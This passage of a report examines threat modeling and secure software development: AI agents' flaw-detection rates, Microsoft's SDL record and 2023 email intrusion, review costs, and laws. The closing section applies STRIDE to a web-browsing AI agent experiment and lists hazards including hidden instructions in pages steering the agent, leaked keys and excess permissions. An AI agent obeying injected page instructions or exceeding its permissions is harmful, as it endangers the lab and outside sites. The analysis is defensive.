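| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals, and they are wide because there were few flaws. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 in reviewing changes is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the agents' instructions based on the flaws the agents had missed, but none of the resulting differences in detection was large enough to rule out chance.

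The instructions for reviewing a change told the agents to report only new problems, and to miss a theoretical issue rather than raise a false alarm. This probably made them too reluctant to report flaws. When they missed a flaw in this task, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each reported nothing about 74 percent of the time, and Opus 4.7 reported nothing 90 percent of the time. In 12 of the 40 cases, Opus 4.7 did not open any file beyond the change. Many of these were tiny changes, such as one altered setting. At Airbnb, small changes like that often introduce permission flaws.

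The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 flagged as dangerous some code that let anyone carry out a privileged operation on behalf of any user, while Sonnet 4.6 described the same code only as unconventional. But in the search of existing code, GPT-5.5 three times read a file containing a well-known unsafe command and reported nothing, although Sonnet 4.6 reliably caught it. A firm might find more flaws by using both models, but the researchers did not test this.

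Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure false alarms for any of the three models. They knew only about flaws that someone had already reported, so they could not tell whether an unexpected finding was a mistake or a new discovery. When Sonnet 4.6 missed the known flaw in existing code, it reported an average of five other issues. In one case, it reported missing permission checks in five closely related parts of the same service, and all five reports could have been correct. An engineer would have had to investigate each reported issue, and we don't know how much of that work would have been wasted.

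The detection rates come from one run per model at one company. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have raised its score. In the search task, the agents started from a list of files, so finding a flaw somewhere in a large codebase would probably be harder. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may find more.

### What a human reviewer still adds

All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw in Airbnb's code. Two of them depend on knowledge that a company's own staff are more likely to have:

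- *Misuse of legitimate features.* The models missed errors in business rules and ways to exhaust a system's resources. The prankster who fills the clinic's schedule with fake bookings is a similar case, because each booking looks normal. Someone who knows how the clinic works would see the problem.
- *Sensitive data that is not labeled as such.* The models could not tell from the code which pieces of information Airbnb meant to keep internal. Similarly, a model might not object to a text message that names the clinic's department unless it understood what the name would reveal.

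Better tools might solve the other two problems. The models did not recognize outside software with published vulnerabilities, but they could look these up if they had access to a database. They also failed to trace data that passed through several services before reaching a dangerous point.

People also have to decide whether a threat is feasible and how much it matters. In the automotive study, both teams found their high-priority threats mainly while working out how an attack would happen, and they repeatedly checked their ideas against their assumptions about the system. The eSTRIDE team relied heavily on its member who knew the product. An AI tool that works only from a diagram lacks that knowledge unless someone writes it down.

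A person can also catch things an AI tool has made up, such as the nonexistent assets that Bakka found, but only if they know the system well. The students who accepted GPT-3.5's first answer hardly checked it. A firm that uses AI to draft its threat models therefore still needs someone who knows the system to review the list and look for missing threats.

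## Does software that has been through these reviews turn out more secure?

Software that has been through these reviews is probably more secure, but no published study appears to show how much of the improvement comes from reviewing designs. Microsoft reported far fewer security flaws in products that went through its new process, the SDL, but it had changed many other things at the same time. A New York City agency strengthened its defenses within months of learning threat modeling, though the study had no comparison group. In 2023, almost two decades after Microsoft introduced the SDL, hackers breached Microsoft's systems and read US officials' email, an intrusion that a government board called preventable.

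### Microsoft's before-and-after figures

Microsoft first measured success by counting security bulletins, the notices it published when it fixed flaws in a product. In a 2004 post for Microsoft, Howard relayed Gates's early figures for Windows, SQL Server (a database program) and Exchange (an email server). Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gave higher totals for Windows but didn't say what period they covered. Microsoft later counted individual vulnerabilities over two and a half years, and Computerworld reported the company's figures for Windows Vista's first year.

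| Comparison | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003: critical or important bulletins in the first 320 days | 40 | 9 | −78% |
| SQL Server 2000: bulletins in the 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 | −77% |
| Exchange 2000: bulletins in the 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 | −86% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003: bulletins, as reported in March 2005 | 62 | 24 | −61% |
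| Windows Server 2003 and its predecessor: vulnerabilities in the first two and a half years | 84 | 49 | −42% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista: vulnerabilities in the first year | 129 | 66 | −49% |

The early drop in Windows bulletins is unlikely to be luck. If each bulletin had been equally likely to fall on either side of the comparison, a split as uneven as 40 to 9 would almost never happen. A split like SQL Server's would happen about 2 percent of the time, and one like Exchange's about 7 percent, so the Exchange result is weak evidence on its own.

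The SQL Server and Exchange figures have another weakness. They compare each product with itself before and after a service pack, a large bundle of fixes that its team released after a security push. People may find a product's easiest flaws early, in which case bulletins would have become rarer even without the push.

Windows Server 2003's advantage also looks smaller in the later figures. The change of measure may explain part of this, since one bulletin can cover several vulnerabilities and the earliest count left out the less serious ones. But some flaws in the new product may also have taken longer to find.

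Lipner and Howard wrote that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims from the early results, because the numbers were small and the periods short. Elsewhere in the same paper, they wrote more confidently that experience "demonstrates" that the SDL was removing and mitigating vulnerabilities as intended.

Vista offered a better test because Howard made a prediction. In Microsoft's *How I will judge Windows Vista Security*, he expected Vista to have up to 50 percent fewer critical vulnerabilities and 30 percent fewer important ones than Windows XP over two years. The first-year total was about half of XP's, which is encouraging, but it leaves out the second year and does not separate critical vulnerabilities from important ones. Microsoft also reported that Vista, despite containing more code, was on track for about half as many vulnerabilities as an updated version of XP.

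Some people told Howard that Vista's result must be a fluke. He replied in a 2008 post for Microsoft that vulnerabilities in SQL Server had fallen too, and referred readers to a colleague's figures without repeating them. SQL Server 2005 is a useful case because, according to Microsoft, it was one of the first three products to go through the complete SDL from start to release. Windows Server 2003 had gone through only part of the process, and only late.

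### What else could explain the drop?

Microsoft made so many changes at once that the totals cannot show which ones worked. Howard credited training, threat modeling, code review, penetration testing, automated code analysis and compiler improvements, among other things. Some compiler improvements make a coding mistake harder to exploit even if nobody finds it.

The timing also makes it hard to credit early design review for any security gains in Windows Server 2003. *Managing Expectations on Trustworthy Computing* (2003) points out that Microsoft halted development for its code review only two years into the development cycle, so developers were reviewing code written before security became a top priority. They could still change parts of the design, but they were no longer designing from scratch.

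Microsoft probably made Windows much more secure by switching off services that most customers did not need, including its web server, IIS. Lipner and Howard counted only one security bulletin for the new version of IIS in the two years after Windows Server 2003 came out, and the flaw was in a component that Windows did not install by default. Lipner told Network World in 2010 that the SDL's biggest gain came from combining more secure code with a smaller attack surface. Customers were safer whatever the cause, but a firm with few unnecessary features to switch off should expect a smaller gain.

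Design review may be partly responsible for those settings, because questioning the attack surface is part of the SDL's design phase. But a company could turn off unused features without drawing a data flow diagram.

Attackers' attention changed as well. Windows 2000 went on sale more than a year before the Code Red worm. By 2003, the worms had given researchers and criminals more reason to study Microsoft's servers, so the fall from 40 bulletins to 9 may understate the improvement. For Vista, the figures probably overstate the improvement. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Computerworld that companies were slow to switch to Vista, which gave attackers a reason to keep concentrating on older versions. He still considered Vista a major improvement over XP.

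### Why flaw counts can mislead

The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them, as Microsoft's 2026 updates show. *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes* (Harper, 2026) reports that the company fixed 570 flaws in July, up from a previous monthly record of 206. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) puts the total at about 620 in August and 972 in September, and attributes the rise to AI tools that search for flaws. *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another record in October, of 1,413.

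Most of the flaws behind the sevenfold rise had presumably been in Microsoft's software for some time, and people and AI tools were now finding them faster. Schneier sees this as a case of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Microsoft has also made AI scanning part of the SDL, so a better process can raise the count, at least at first, and October's total alone doesn't show that the SDL was failing.

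Even the number of fixes is uncertain. Alspach (2026), in *Microsoft's Gigantic AI-Fueled Bug Disclosure Signals New Era For Security*, reported that the July update might cover more than 600 vulnerabilities, not 570.

The older comparisons have the same problem, because the bulletins from a product's first year count only the flaws that someone found and reported in that time. *From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, a post that an AI agent wrote for a security researcher's blog, describes an AI audit of leaked Windows 2000 source code. Four of the audit's findings matched published vulnerabilities in exactly the same code, and 20 more were closely related to published ones. The AI may have known about some of these vulnerabilities from its training.

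Bulletins also omit some of a company's successes. LeBlanc, Howard's co-author, noted in Microsoft's *Securing Existing Code* that outsiders cannot see how many incoming problems Microsoft's current practices had already caught. Pescatore wanted a measure closer to what customers experience, based on which flaws attackers target and how much trouble the fixes cause.

Lipner and Howard describe a check that depends less on how hard people search for flaws. When an outsider reported a vulnerability in an old version of a product, Microsoft tested whether the same attack would work on the version under development. In a growing number of cases, it did not. This comparison is fairer because it uses the same attack on both versions, but it cannot reveal flaws that exist only in the new code. They do not say how many attacks Microsoft tested or what share the new versions blocked.

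### Threat modeling in New York City

The best evidence from outside Microsoft comes from New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems. For *The Battle for New York* (2018), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modeling to 25 of Cyber Command's 67 employees. None had used a threat modeling method at work. Each took a one-hour class, practicing on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars* and a fictional online shop, and then had a one-hour individual session on their own job.

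They used a method called Center of Gravity, adapted from military planning. An employee states a goal, lists everything that helps to achieve it and picks the one asset that the rest depend on. At the clinic, this might be the appointment database. The employee then works out what the asset needs to function, what could disrupt it and how to prevent that. The method covers accidents as well as attacks, and six participants raised human error, such as a typing mistake in a configuration file.

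Participants took an average of 37 minutes to complete the analysis and proposed 147 mitigations in total. Stevens and colleagues describe 64 percent of these as new, but participants considered only 33 percent entirely new and another 31 percent improvements to existing defenses. They thought the city had already done enough about the rest.

Two of the agency's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats their authors had identified, although only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. The researchers had included a fictitious participant's work as a check, and the leaders rejected it. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their own ideas.

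The researchers then looked at what three of the new defenses had done after 120 days:

- *Monitoring.* The agency installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines that nobody had been watching. It detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical, and staff were able to respond. The engineer in charge believed that any of the attempts could otherwise have led to a successful attack or an outage.
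- *Logins.* The agency required a second login step, in addition to a password, for 80 accounts. The extra step stopped attackers from taking over five accounts with special privileges.
- *Outside testing.* One participant suggested paying outsiders to look for flaws. In a 24-hour trial, 17 researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server, and the agency fixed them.

These are real benefits for about 50 hours of employees' time, plus the work of putting the ideas into practice. But the study had no comparison group, and extra login steps and better monitoring are standard advice, so the agency might have made some of the same improvements without threat modeling. Stevens and colleagues reply that the agency already followed the relevant security standards and still had not taken these steps. Even if the ideas were obvious, the exercise may have prompted people to act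 on them.

The participants were also volunteers, who may have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues. The results measure the new tools more directly than threat modeling. Monitoring software might also have detected hundreds of attempts if it had been installed on 1,331 machines chosen at random. The outside researchers found the three server flaws, and threat modeling contributed only by leading someone to suggest inviting those researchers.

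The study provides little evidence about STRIDE or about reviewing software before release, because the participants used a different method to defend a network that was already running.

To isolate the effect of design review, researchers would need to compare projects that differed only in whether someone had reviewed the design. Microsoft's figure for the bugs that threat modeling found in its 2002 push comes closest, but it doesn't come from such a comparison. The experiments on accuracy measured how many threats people found, not whether the software later became more secure.

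### The 2023 email intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft-hosted email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, and into more than 500 individual accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Investigators believe the hackers were spying for China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents.

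Microsoft's email service checks a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, before letting someone in. The hackers forged tokens using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

Two further mistakes let the stolen key work on government mailboxes, though it was meant only for consumer accounts. Customers had asked Microsoft for a single list of valid keys covering both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software that checks tokens, so the business email system accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.

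Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced old keys automatically for business accounts but by hand for consumer accounts. In 2021, after a major outage linked to this manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. No system warned staff that an old key was still in use.

The State Department discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It noted that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, and that Microsoft took six months to correct an inaccurate public explanation of the theft. The Board was also troubled by a separate intrusion, disclosed by Microsoft in January 2024, in which Russian hackers reached sensitive corporate email.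 It quoted Gates's 2002 memo about choosing security over new features and said that Microsoft had drifted from it.

### Did the lifecycle fail, or did management?

The token-checking error is the part of the incident that a design review should have caught. The combined key list connected two systems that were supposed to stay separate. STRIDE's spoofing prompt could have led a team to ask whether someone with a consumer key could pose as a business user. The Board does not mention a threat model in its account of the error, so it is unclear whether the team skipped this step or overlooked the threat.

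Other failures fell outside the SDL's normal coverage. Microsoft had designed its consumer login system before the SDL existed. Teams mainly apply the SDL when they build or change software, but Microsoft decided to stop replacing keys in a system already in use, so there was no new release to trigger a Final Security Review. The same hackers had also entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought, and a product review would not normally cover employees' laptops.

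Management priorities explain much of the rest. The danger of stolen keys was well known by 2021. After a wave of attacks on Google and other companies in 2009, Google rebuilt its login system so that it could check many tokens against a record of those it had issued. It also automated key replacement where possible. Microsoft had already automated key replacement for business accounts, but managers had not given the consumer system enough priority. Another threat model might have listed the danger again, but the company would still have had to fund the fix.

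The Board similarly concluded that Microsoft's decisions had put too little weight on security investment and risk management. It recommended that Microsoft consider giving new features lower priority until security had improved substantially. It also told cloud providers to design their login systems based on a "rigorous threat model", so it evidently saw threat modeling as part of the solution.

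The intrusion shows that a company can have a mandatory review process for almost two decades and still leave one of its most important systems poorly protected. A single intrusion is too little evidence to judge whether the SDL makes products more secure on average, because even a good process will sometimes miss a serious flaw.

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the Board was still investigating. By April 2025, the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months, according to its *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, roughly 15 times as much as the Windows shutdown in 2002.

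*Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputed Microsoft's claim that the SFI was the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, because the company had not stopped developing its main products as it did in 2002. The comparison is partly about priorities, since a company can assign thousands of engineers to security while others keep adding features, but pausing development forces everyone to put security first for a while.

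Microsoft said in its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) that it had fully met three of the initiative's objectives, nearly completed three more and made significant progress on 12. According to its *Securing our future* (2026), logins that resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their credentials, now protect 99.97 percent of the combinations of users and devices at the company. Microsoft also reports having removed 1.4 million unused apps and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, such as systems and stored data.

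Some of the changes address the gaps that the intrusion exposed. Microsoft now has deputy security chiefs and a central register of risks, which should make it harder for managers to lose track of a known danger. It also says it has learned to check its basic protections continuously instead of relying on periodic audits. A continuous check of key age would have flagged the 2016 key.

Microsoft has also built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, login settings, network and current state together. It could find weaknesses that a review of the code alone would miss, such as a harmless-looking setting that becomes dangerous when combined with another. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the system's findings, but this precision figure doesn't show how many weaknesses it misses. The other figures mostly count completed work and don't show whether intrusions have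 become rarer or less harmful.

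## What do the reviews cost, and why are they often done late or skipped?

A threat model usually takes a team between a few hours and a few days, although published figures range from half an hour to three weeks. Many teams make one only after their system is in use, and rarely update it. Practitioners mostly blame a shortage of security specialists and pressure to deliver new features. Firms often justify early review by claiming that a flaw costs 100 times as much to fix late, but a study of 171 projects did not find this effect.

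### Hours, training and specialists

Firms and researchers have reported very different times, partly because they count different things:

| Review | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's rapid assessment of a service | 30 minutes, usually with two people | Mozilla's own target |
| Center of Gravity analysis at New York City Cyber Command | 37 minutes per person | Researchers' measurement |
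| STRIDE model at Snowflake | 2 to 6 hours | Snowflake's own estimate |
| STRIDE model by a team of students | 25 person-hours | Researchers' measurement |
| Full threat modeling review | 2 to 3 weeks | Mandiant consultants' estimate |

Only the student figure totals a whole team's time. If four engineers each spent six hours on one of Snowflake's larger models, that would be 24 person-hours, about as many as the students needed.

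Vendors' surveys give higher numbers. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports an average of more than 12 days per threat model. Security Compass, which sells software for this work, commissioned the survey of 130 people, mostly in the United States, at companies with at least 500 developers. Respondents said whether each of five steps, such as drawing diagrams or holding meetings, took minutes, hours, days or weeks. The analysts counted "hours" as 0.3 days, "days" as 3 and "weeks" as 15.

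This method gives a few slow companies a lot of influence. Only 8 to 11 percent of respondents chose "weeks" for each step, but those answers account for more than half of the 12 days. The median answer for every step was "hours", and five such steps would take about a day and a half.

Training adds little time per person, usually two hours or less at Cyber Command and Microsoft. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organizations. The introduction before a session ranged from two or three slides to about 45 minutes, and some organizations also ran separate workshops.

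Such short training does not make a team independent. One Dutch interviewee thought teams could do most of the work themselves after seeing it done once, but needed a security expert for the last 5 percent. Another organization had hired an outside expert to introduce threat modeling, and an employee shadowed the expert for three months. Experts are therefore the scarcer resource, and several interviewees said their security teams could not support every development team.

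Waiting for those experts can delay a project more than the review itself. Projects at Snowflake sometimes waited weeks for a few hours of work. Some Dutch teams asked for a session just before their deadline, when the security team had no free slot. No firm has published measurements of how much design reviews delay its releases.

### Does reviewing early save money?

The usual economic argument is that a flaw becomes far more expensive to fix as a project goes on. In Security Compass's survey, 52 percent of respondents gave lower costs as a reason for building security in from the start. Many presentations and sales brochures put the increase at up to 100 times.

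The figure goes back to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defense contractor TRW. He published data from large projects at TRW, IBM and other companies in the 1970s and in a 1981 textbook. Correcting a mistake in the requirements after the software was in use could cost 100 times as much as correcting it at the start. People who repeat the claim often leave out that the ratio was closer to four or five for small projects.

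Another version of the claim is attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, a software consultant, traced it to a 1987 textbook that cited course notes from 1981. The institute was an internal IBM training program, and nobody has produced the data behind the notes.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Tim Menzies, William Nichols and colleagues tested the general claim that problems take more effort to fix the longer they are left. Using records from 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014, they compared the effort of resolving problems soon after they arose with that of resolving them in later phases. Late fixes did not consistently take much more effort. The researchers suggest that the effect may be a relic of older ways of building software, or may occur only in certain kinds of project.

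Their result has limits too. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which engineers log their time and look for defects early, so less careful teams might have more trouble with late fixes. The study also covered defects of every kind, and it measured the work of fixing them but not what happens when an attacker finds a flaw first.

One multiplier cannot cover every flaw, as the clinic from the STRIDE example illustrates. Removing the department's name from a text message takes a few minutes before or after launch. Replacing predictable login codes is harder once thousands of patients have them, because the clinic has to issue new codes and answer calls from people who cannot log in. If someone has already copied the patient list, the clinic cannot make it private again.

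The economic case for a review therefore depends on which flaws it finds, how hard they would be to change later, and how much damage they could do in the meantime. It is strongest for systems that could do serious or irreversible harm. A firm can't calculate its savings by simply assuming that a late fix would cost 100 times as much as an early one.

By Security Compass's figures, a threat model would have to prevent roughly five critical or high-risk vulnerabilities to save as much staff time as it takes. The method that gives 12 days for a threat model gives about 2.5 days for fixing one such vulnerability. The middle answers, 1.5 days for the threat model and 0.3 for the fix, give about the same ratio. This estimate leaves out any damage from attacks.

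Ninety-eight percent of the respondents believed that threat modeling prevented more than ten serious vulnerabilities per application each year, but this is uncertain because they were estimating how many flaws would otherwise have appeared. No respondent said that their company lacked a formal measure of effectiveness. The Dutch practitioners were less confident. One said that security cannot really be measured, and called the value of threat modeling "an article of faith".

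### How many firms review their designs?

The most detailed count comes from the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of companies' software security programs. The security company Black Duck, which runs the study, based the sixteenth edition on interviews at 111 organizations with about 223,700 developers, an average of roughly 2,000 each. Its announcement of that edition gives no figure for design reviews (Black Duck, 2026). The previous edition covered 121 firms, and its scorecard appears in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*.

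| Activity | Firms | Share of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated tools to review code | 106 | 88% |
| Hire outside penetration testers | 104 | 86% |
| Review security features, such as logins and encryption | 99 | 82% |
| Review the design of high-risk applications | 56 | 46% |
| Analyze designs using a defined process | 37 | 31% |

Most of these firms check the parts of a design meant to provide security, which BSIMM calls a "security feature review". But in such a review, reviewers could approve the clinic's login system without noticing what the reminder message reveals. Fewer than half of the firms review the whole design even for their riskiest applications, while nearly nine in ten pay outsiders to attack the software once it is built.

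The share among all software firms is probably lower, because the firms in BSIMM are mostly large, already have security programs and chose to have Black Duck assess them. The scorecard also shows only whether a firm does an activity, not how many of its applications benefit.

Other surveys mainly reach people who already do threat modeling. Threat Modeling Connect's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report* covers more than 60 organizations, most of which make between 10 and 100 threat models a year. STRIDE is the most common approach, used by 88 percent, usually with parts of other methods. 52 percent of respondents have no regular reporting to management, so managers at those companies may not know which threats their teams have left open.

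These percentages reflect enthusiasts more than the industry. The survey had more than 50 questions and took about an hour. A reader commenting on Threat Modeling Connect's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here* counted 73 complete responses and suspected selection bias, because most participants probably came from the community's own followers. The organizers call the report independent of vendors, but IriusRisk, which sells a threat modeling tool, supports Threat Modeling Connect.

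In Security Compass's survey, only 45 percent of respondents said they typically make a threat model for every release, and 37 percent said they make one only for a product's first release. One-third said threat modeling covers more than three-quarters of their applications. Many changes therefore reach customers without a new threat model, even at large companies that treat the practice as a priority.

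### Why reviews come late, or only once

Verreydt and colleagues' interviews, held in 2022 and 2023, help explain the gap. The seven organizations work in energy, finance, transport, shipping and the public sector, and each has thousands of employees. Most had introduced threat modeling within the previous five or six years, when they were already running many high-risk systems that nobody had analyzed. Their security teams were still working through that backlog at the time of the interviews.

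This leaves the specialists less time for new designs. A new system may then go live without a review and join the backlog, so one delay can lead to more unless the organization adds staff or reviews fewer systems in depth, which triage helps it do.

Development teams usually decided for themselves whether to ask for a session, although some organizations required one for sensitive or critical applications. Interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that teams should revisit their threat models, but few teams did. None of the organizations had software that would prompt a new review after a significant change.

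Even starting a review can be tedious. Diagrams were often out of date, so teams began sessions by working out what their system looked like. One interviewee considered this a waste of time, but others found it useful because it gave teams a reason to correct their documentation.

People also lose focus in long sessions, especially when one or two participants dominate. One interviewee complained that the time STRIDE takes grows "exponentially" with the number of data flows. The standard table has only three prompts per flow, so the growth should be closer to linear, but a system with 100 flows still has 300 prompts for its flows alone.

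Following up was harder than holding the session. Security teams pursued some severe problems but left the rest to the development team and its product owner, who decides what the team works on next. A product owner could put new features first and ignore the threats. Some fixes also needed help from another team or from an outside company that hosted the software. Later penetration tests often found the same problems.

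A late review also leaves fewer options. Some interviewees described finding design problems in finished software that were practically impossible to fix. By contrast, one organization made a threat model while still choosing a product to buy, and interviewees said this later prevented a ransomware attack.

The situation may be worse than these interviews suggest, because most of the interviewees promoted threat modeling at work and the study included no organization that had tried it and given up. Verreydt and colleagues deliberately gave no percentages because they interviewed only 13 people.

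Threat modeling is harder for teams that work in short sprints because their design keeps changing. Daniela Soares Cruzes and colleagues studied five agile projects at one company as it adopted STRIDE, and found difficulties similar to those in the Netherlands. Karin Bernsmed, Cruzes and two colleagues later combined four studies of agile projects and found that developers were the main participants in threat modeling and needed a better way to fit it into their normal work. A Dutch interviewee likewise called STRIDE cumbersome in a sprint.

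Cost and customers' attitudes also affect how companies prioritize security. Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 15 companies. Seventeen of the practitioners described threat modeling as part of their work, but often in a light form. In ten interviews, practitioners said cost kept some companies from putting security ahead of other features early in a project. A developer of real estate software gave the usual order of priority as "functionality, performance, security". Companies whose customers did not take security seriously were less likely to do threat modeling at all.

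*Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025) reports similar pressures at German companies, based on interviews with 19 experts from 12 companies about secure development in general. The complexity of security came up most often (12 mentions), followed by constant change (eight) and high costs (seven). Interviewees also mentioned extra workload (six) and conflicts with other priorities (five). Only three explicitly named a lack of experts, but others implied it, including some who described developers handling security on top of their normal jobs.

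Volunteers have even less reason to spend time on reviews. For *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard* (2025), Kaur, Powers and colleagues interviewed 25 open-source developers. Almost all (22 to 24) considered threats only when something prompted them to. They worried that a formal process would take too long, drive away contributors and produce documents that soon went out of date. A few did not think about security until other people began using their project.

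Some of these developers saw STRIDE as a heavy process and may have overestimated the work, since a team can apply its six categories to one new feature in a short discussion. On one large project, the company's security team made the full threat model and turned it into a checklist that every developer used when reviewing code, so most contributors could benefit from the analysis without learning the method.

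Kaur and colleagues mainly approached people who worked on security-related projects and excluded anyone who never thought about threats. Structured threat modeling is therefore probably even rarer in open-source software as a whole than in their sample.

### Should a firm make reviews compulsory?

Many practitioners fear that people will do a compulsory review only to satisfy the requirement. In *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a longer report on the same interviews, one participant said that developers lose enthusiasm for threat modeling once they are forced to do it. Another worried that developers would stop writing problems down if the document became evidence of compliance. That would be worse than losing the time spent on the review, because a reviewer could no longer see which threats the team knew about.

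An open-source developer said that people had used threat modeling frameworks to convince themselves they were secure because they had ticked every box, and that an outside expert could have challenged them.

These accounts are plausible, but none of the studies compared teams that had to do a review with similar teams that chose to. The Dutch organizations took a mostly voluntary approach and had late reviews, few updates and unreliable follow-up. Requiring reviews might fix some of these problems, but it would not create more specialists or correct old diagrams.

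Microsoft is the main example in favor of a mandate, although its falling vulnerability counts do not show that the mandate itself worked. Its experience also partly supports the critics, because two years after the SDL began, many engineers were following a required procedure they did not understand.

Microsoft also backed the requirement with security advisors, a simpler method and independent checks. A company that copied only the requirement would probably get more documents and a longer queue for reviews. Limiting the requirement to high-risk systems and making a named person responsible for following up each threat would avoid much of that burden.

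Some evidence suggests that regulation changes what companies do. In interviews by Hermann and colleagues, the five practitioners who reported formal threat modeling based on diagrams all worked in regulated fields such as cars or medical devices. This doesn't show that their products were safer, and companies in those fields might take more care even without regulation because a failure could injure someone.

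A rule can also encourage companies to do the work once and stop. Carmakers have to meet security regulations before they can sell a vehicle. In Security Compass's survey, 72 percent of automotive respondents made a threat model only for the first release, and 11 percent made one for every release. Few of the survey's 130 respondents were in the automotive group, so the exact percentages mean little. In financial services, another heavily regulated field, 60 percent made one for every release.

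### What the law requires

Lawmakers have increasingly taken the decision away from firms. Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to show reasonable assurance that the devices are secure before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will clear them for sale. FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model of the whole system, including the networks and other products the device connects to. The law does not mention threat modeling and the guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can try to satisfy the agency in another way.

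The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that can connect to another device or a network. It requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks, use the results in design and development, and keep the assessment up to date, but it does not prescribe STRIDE or any other method. The Act entered into force in December 2024. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and the duty to assess risks applies from December 2027.

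Companies are already preparing, but the reported changes mostly concern work other than design review. Black Duck found that nearly 30 percent more organizations were producing lists of the components in their software, and that efforts to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities grew by more than 40 percent. It attributes these increases to the European law and to US government demands, and does not report a similar rise in design reviews. It is much easier for a regulator to check that a list of components exists than to judge whether a team thought carefully about its design.

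Detailed rules also have drawbacks. An architect at a German financial company told Mattukat and colleagues that 2,000 pages of security guidelines left little room for creativity. The American and European requirements apply to products that companies put on the market, so they would not normally cover experiments that a company runs only for its own research.

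## Which hazards of AI research would a security threat model catch, and which would it miss?

A STRIDE threat model of an AI experiment should catch many ordinary security problems, such as leaked credentials, excess permissions and missing logs. It is more likely to miss accidents that involve no attacker, harm to people outside the lab, and the dangers of whatever the experiment produces. A team can catch some of these hazards by treating the AI model as an untrusted insider. Threat modeling methods written for AI systems help with new kinds of attack, but the three that researchers compared in 2026 all missed the danger of giving an AI system too much freedom to act.

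### One experiment, 49 prompts

Suppose a lab wants to measure how well an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as write text) handles everyday tasks on the web. The agent has live internet access. The team's diagram has 14 elements, and the STRIDE table assigns them 49 prompts.

| Element type | In the experiment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Researcher, public website | 4 |
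| Process | Agent, tool runner, grader | 18 |
| Data store | Tasks, transcripts | 6 |
| Data flow | Seven flows | 21 |
| Total | 14 elements | 49 |

The researcher gives the tasks to the grader, a program that stores them and later scores the results. The agent reads a task and tells the tool runner what to do. The tool runner is an ordinary program that carries out each action, such as opening a page on the public website, and saves a record in the transcripts. The grader reads the transcripts and reports the scores to the researcher. This makes seven flows if each two-way exchange counts as one. Because the transcripts are also a log, applying the table strictly adds a fiftieth prompt, for repudiation.

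Several prompts lead straight to real hazards:

| Prompt | Hazard | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Information disclosure from the tool runner | The agent finds a secret key and reveals it to a website | Keep keys where the agent cannot reach them |
| Elevation of privilege by the agent | The agent uses permissions that its task does not require | Grant only the permissions needed |
| Tampering with the flow from the website | A page contains hidden instructions for the agent | Limit what the agent can do after reading outside text |
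| Denial of service on the same flow | Hundreds of copies of the agent overload the website | Cap the number of requests |
| Repudiation by the tool runner | A website's owner complains, and the lab cannot tell whether its agent was responsible | Record every action with its time |

The overloaded website is the easiest of these to miss. A team working through the table would normally ask whether someone could cut off the lab's access to the website, but the bigger danger is that the lab's own traffic will block everyone else's access.

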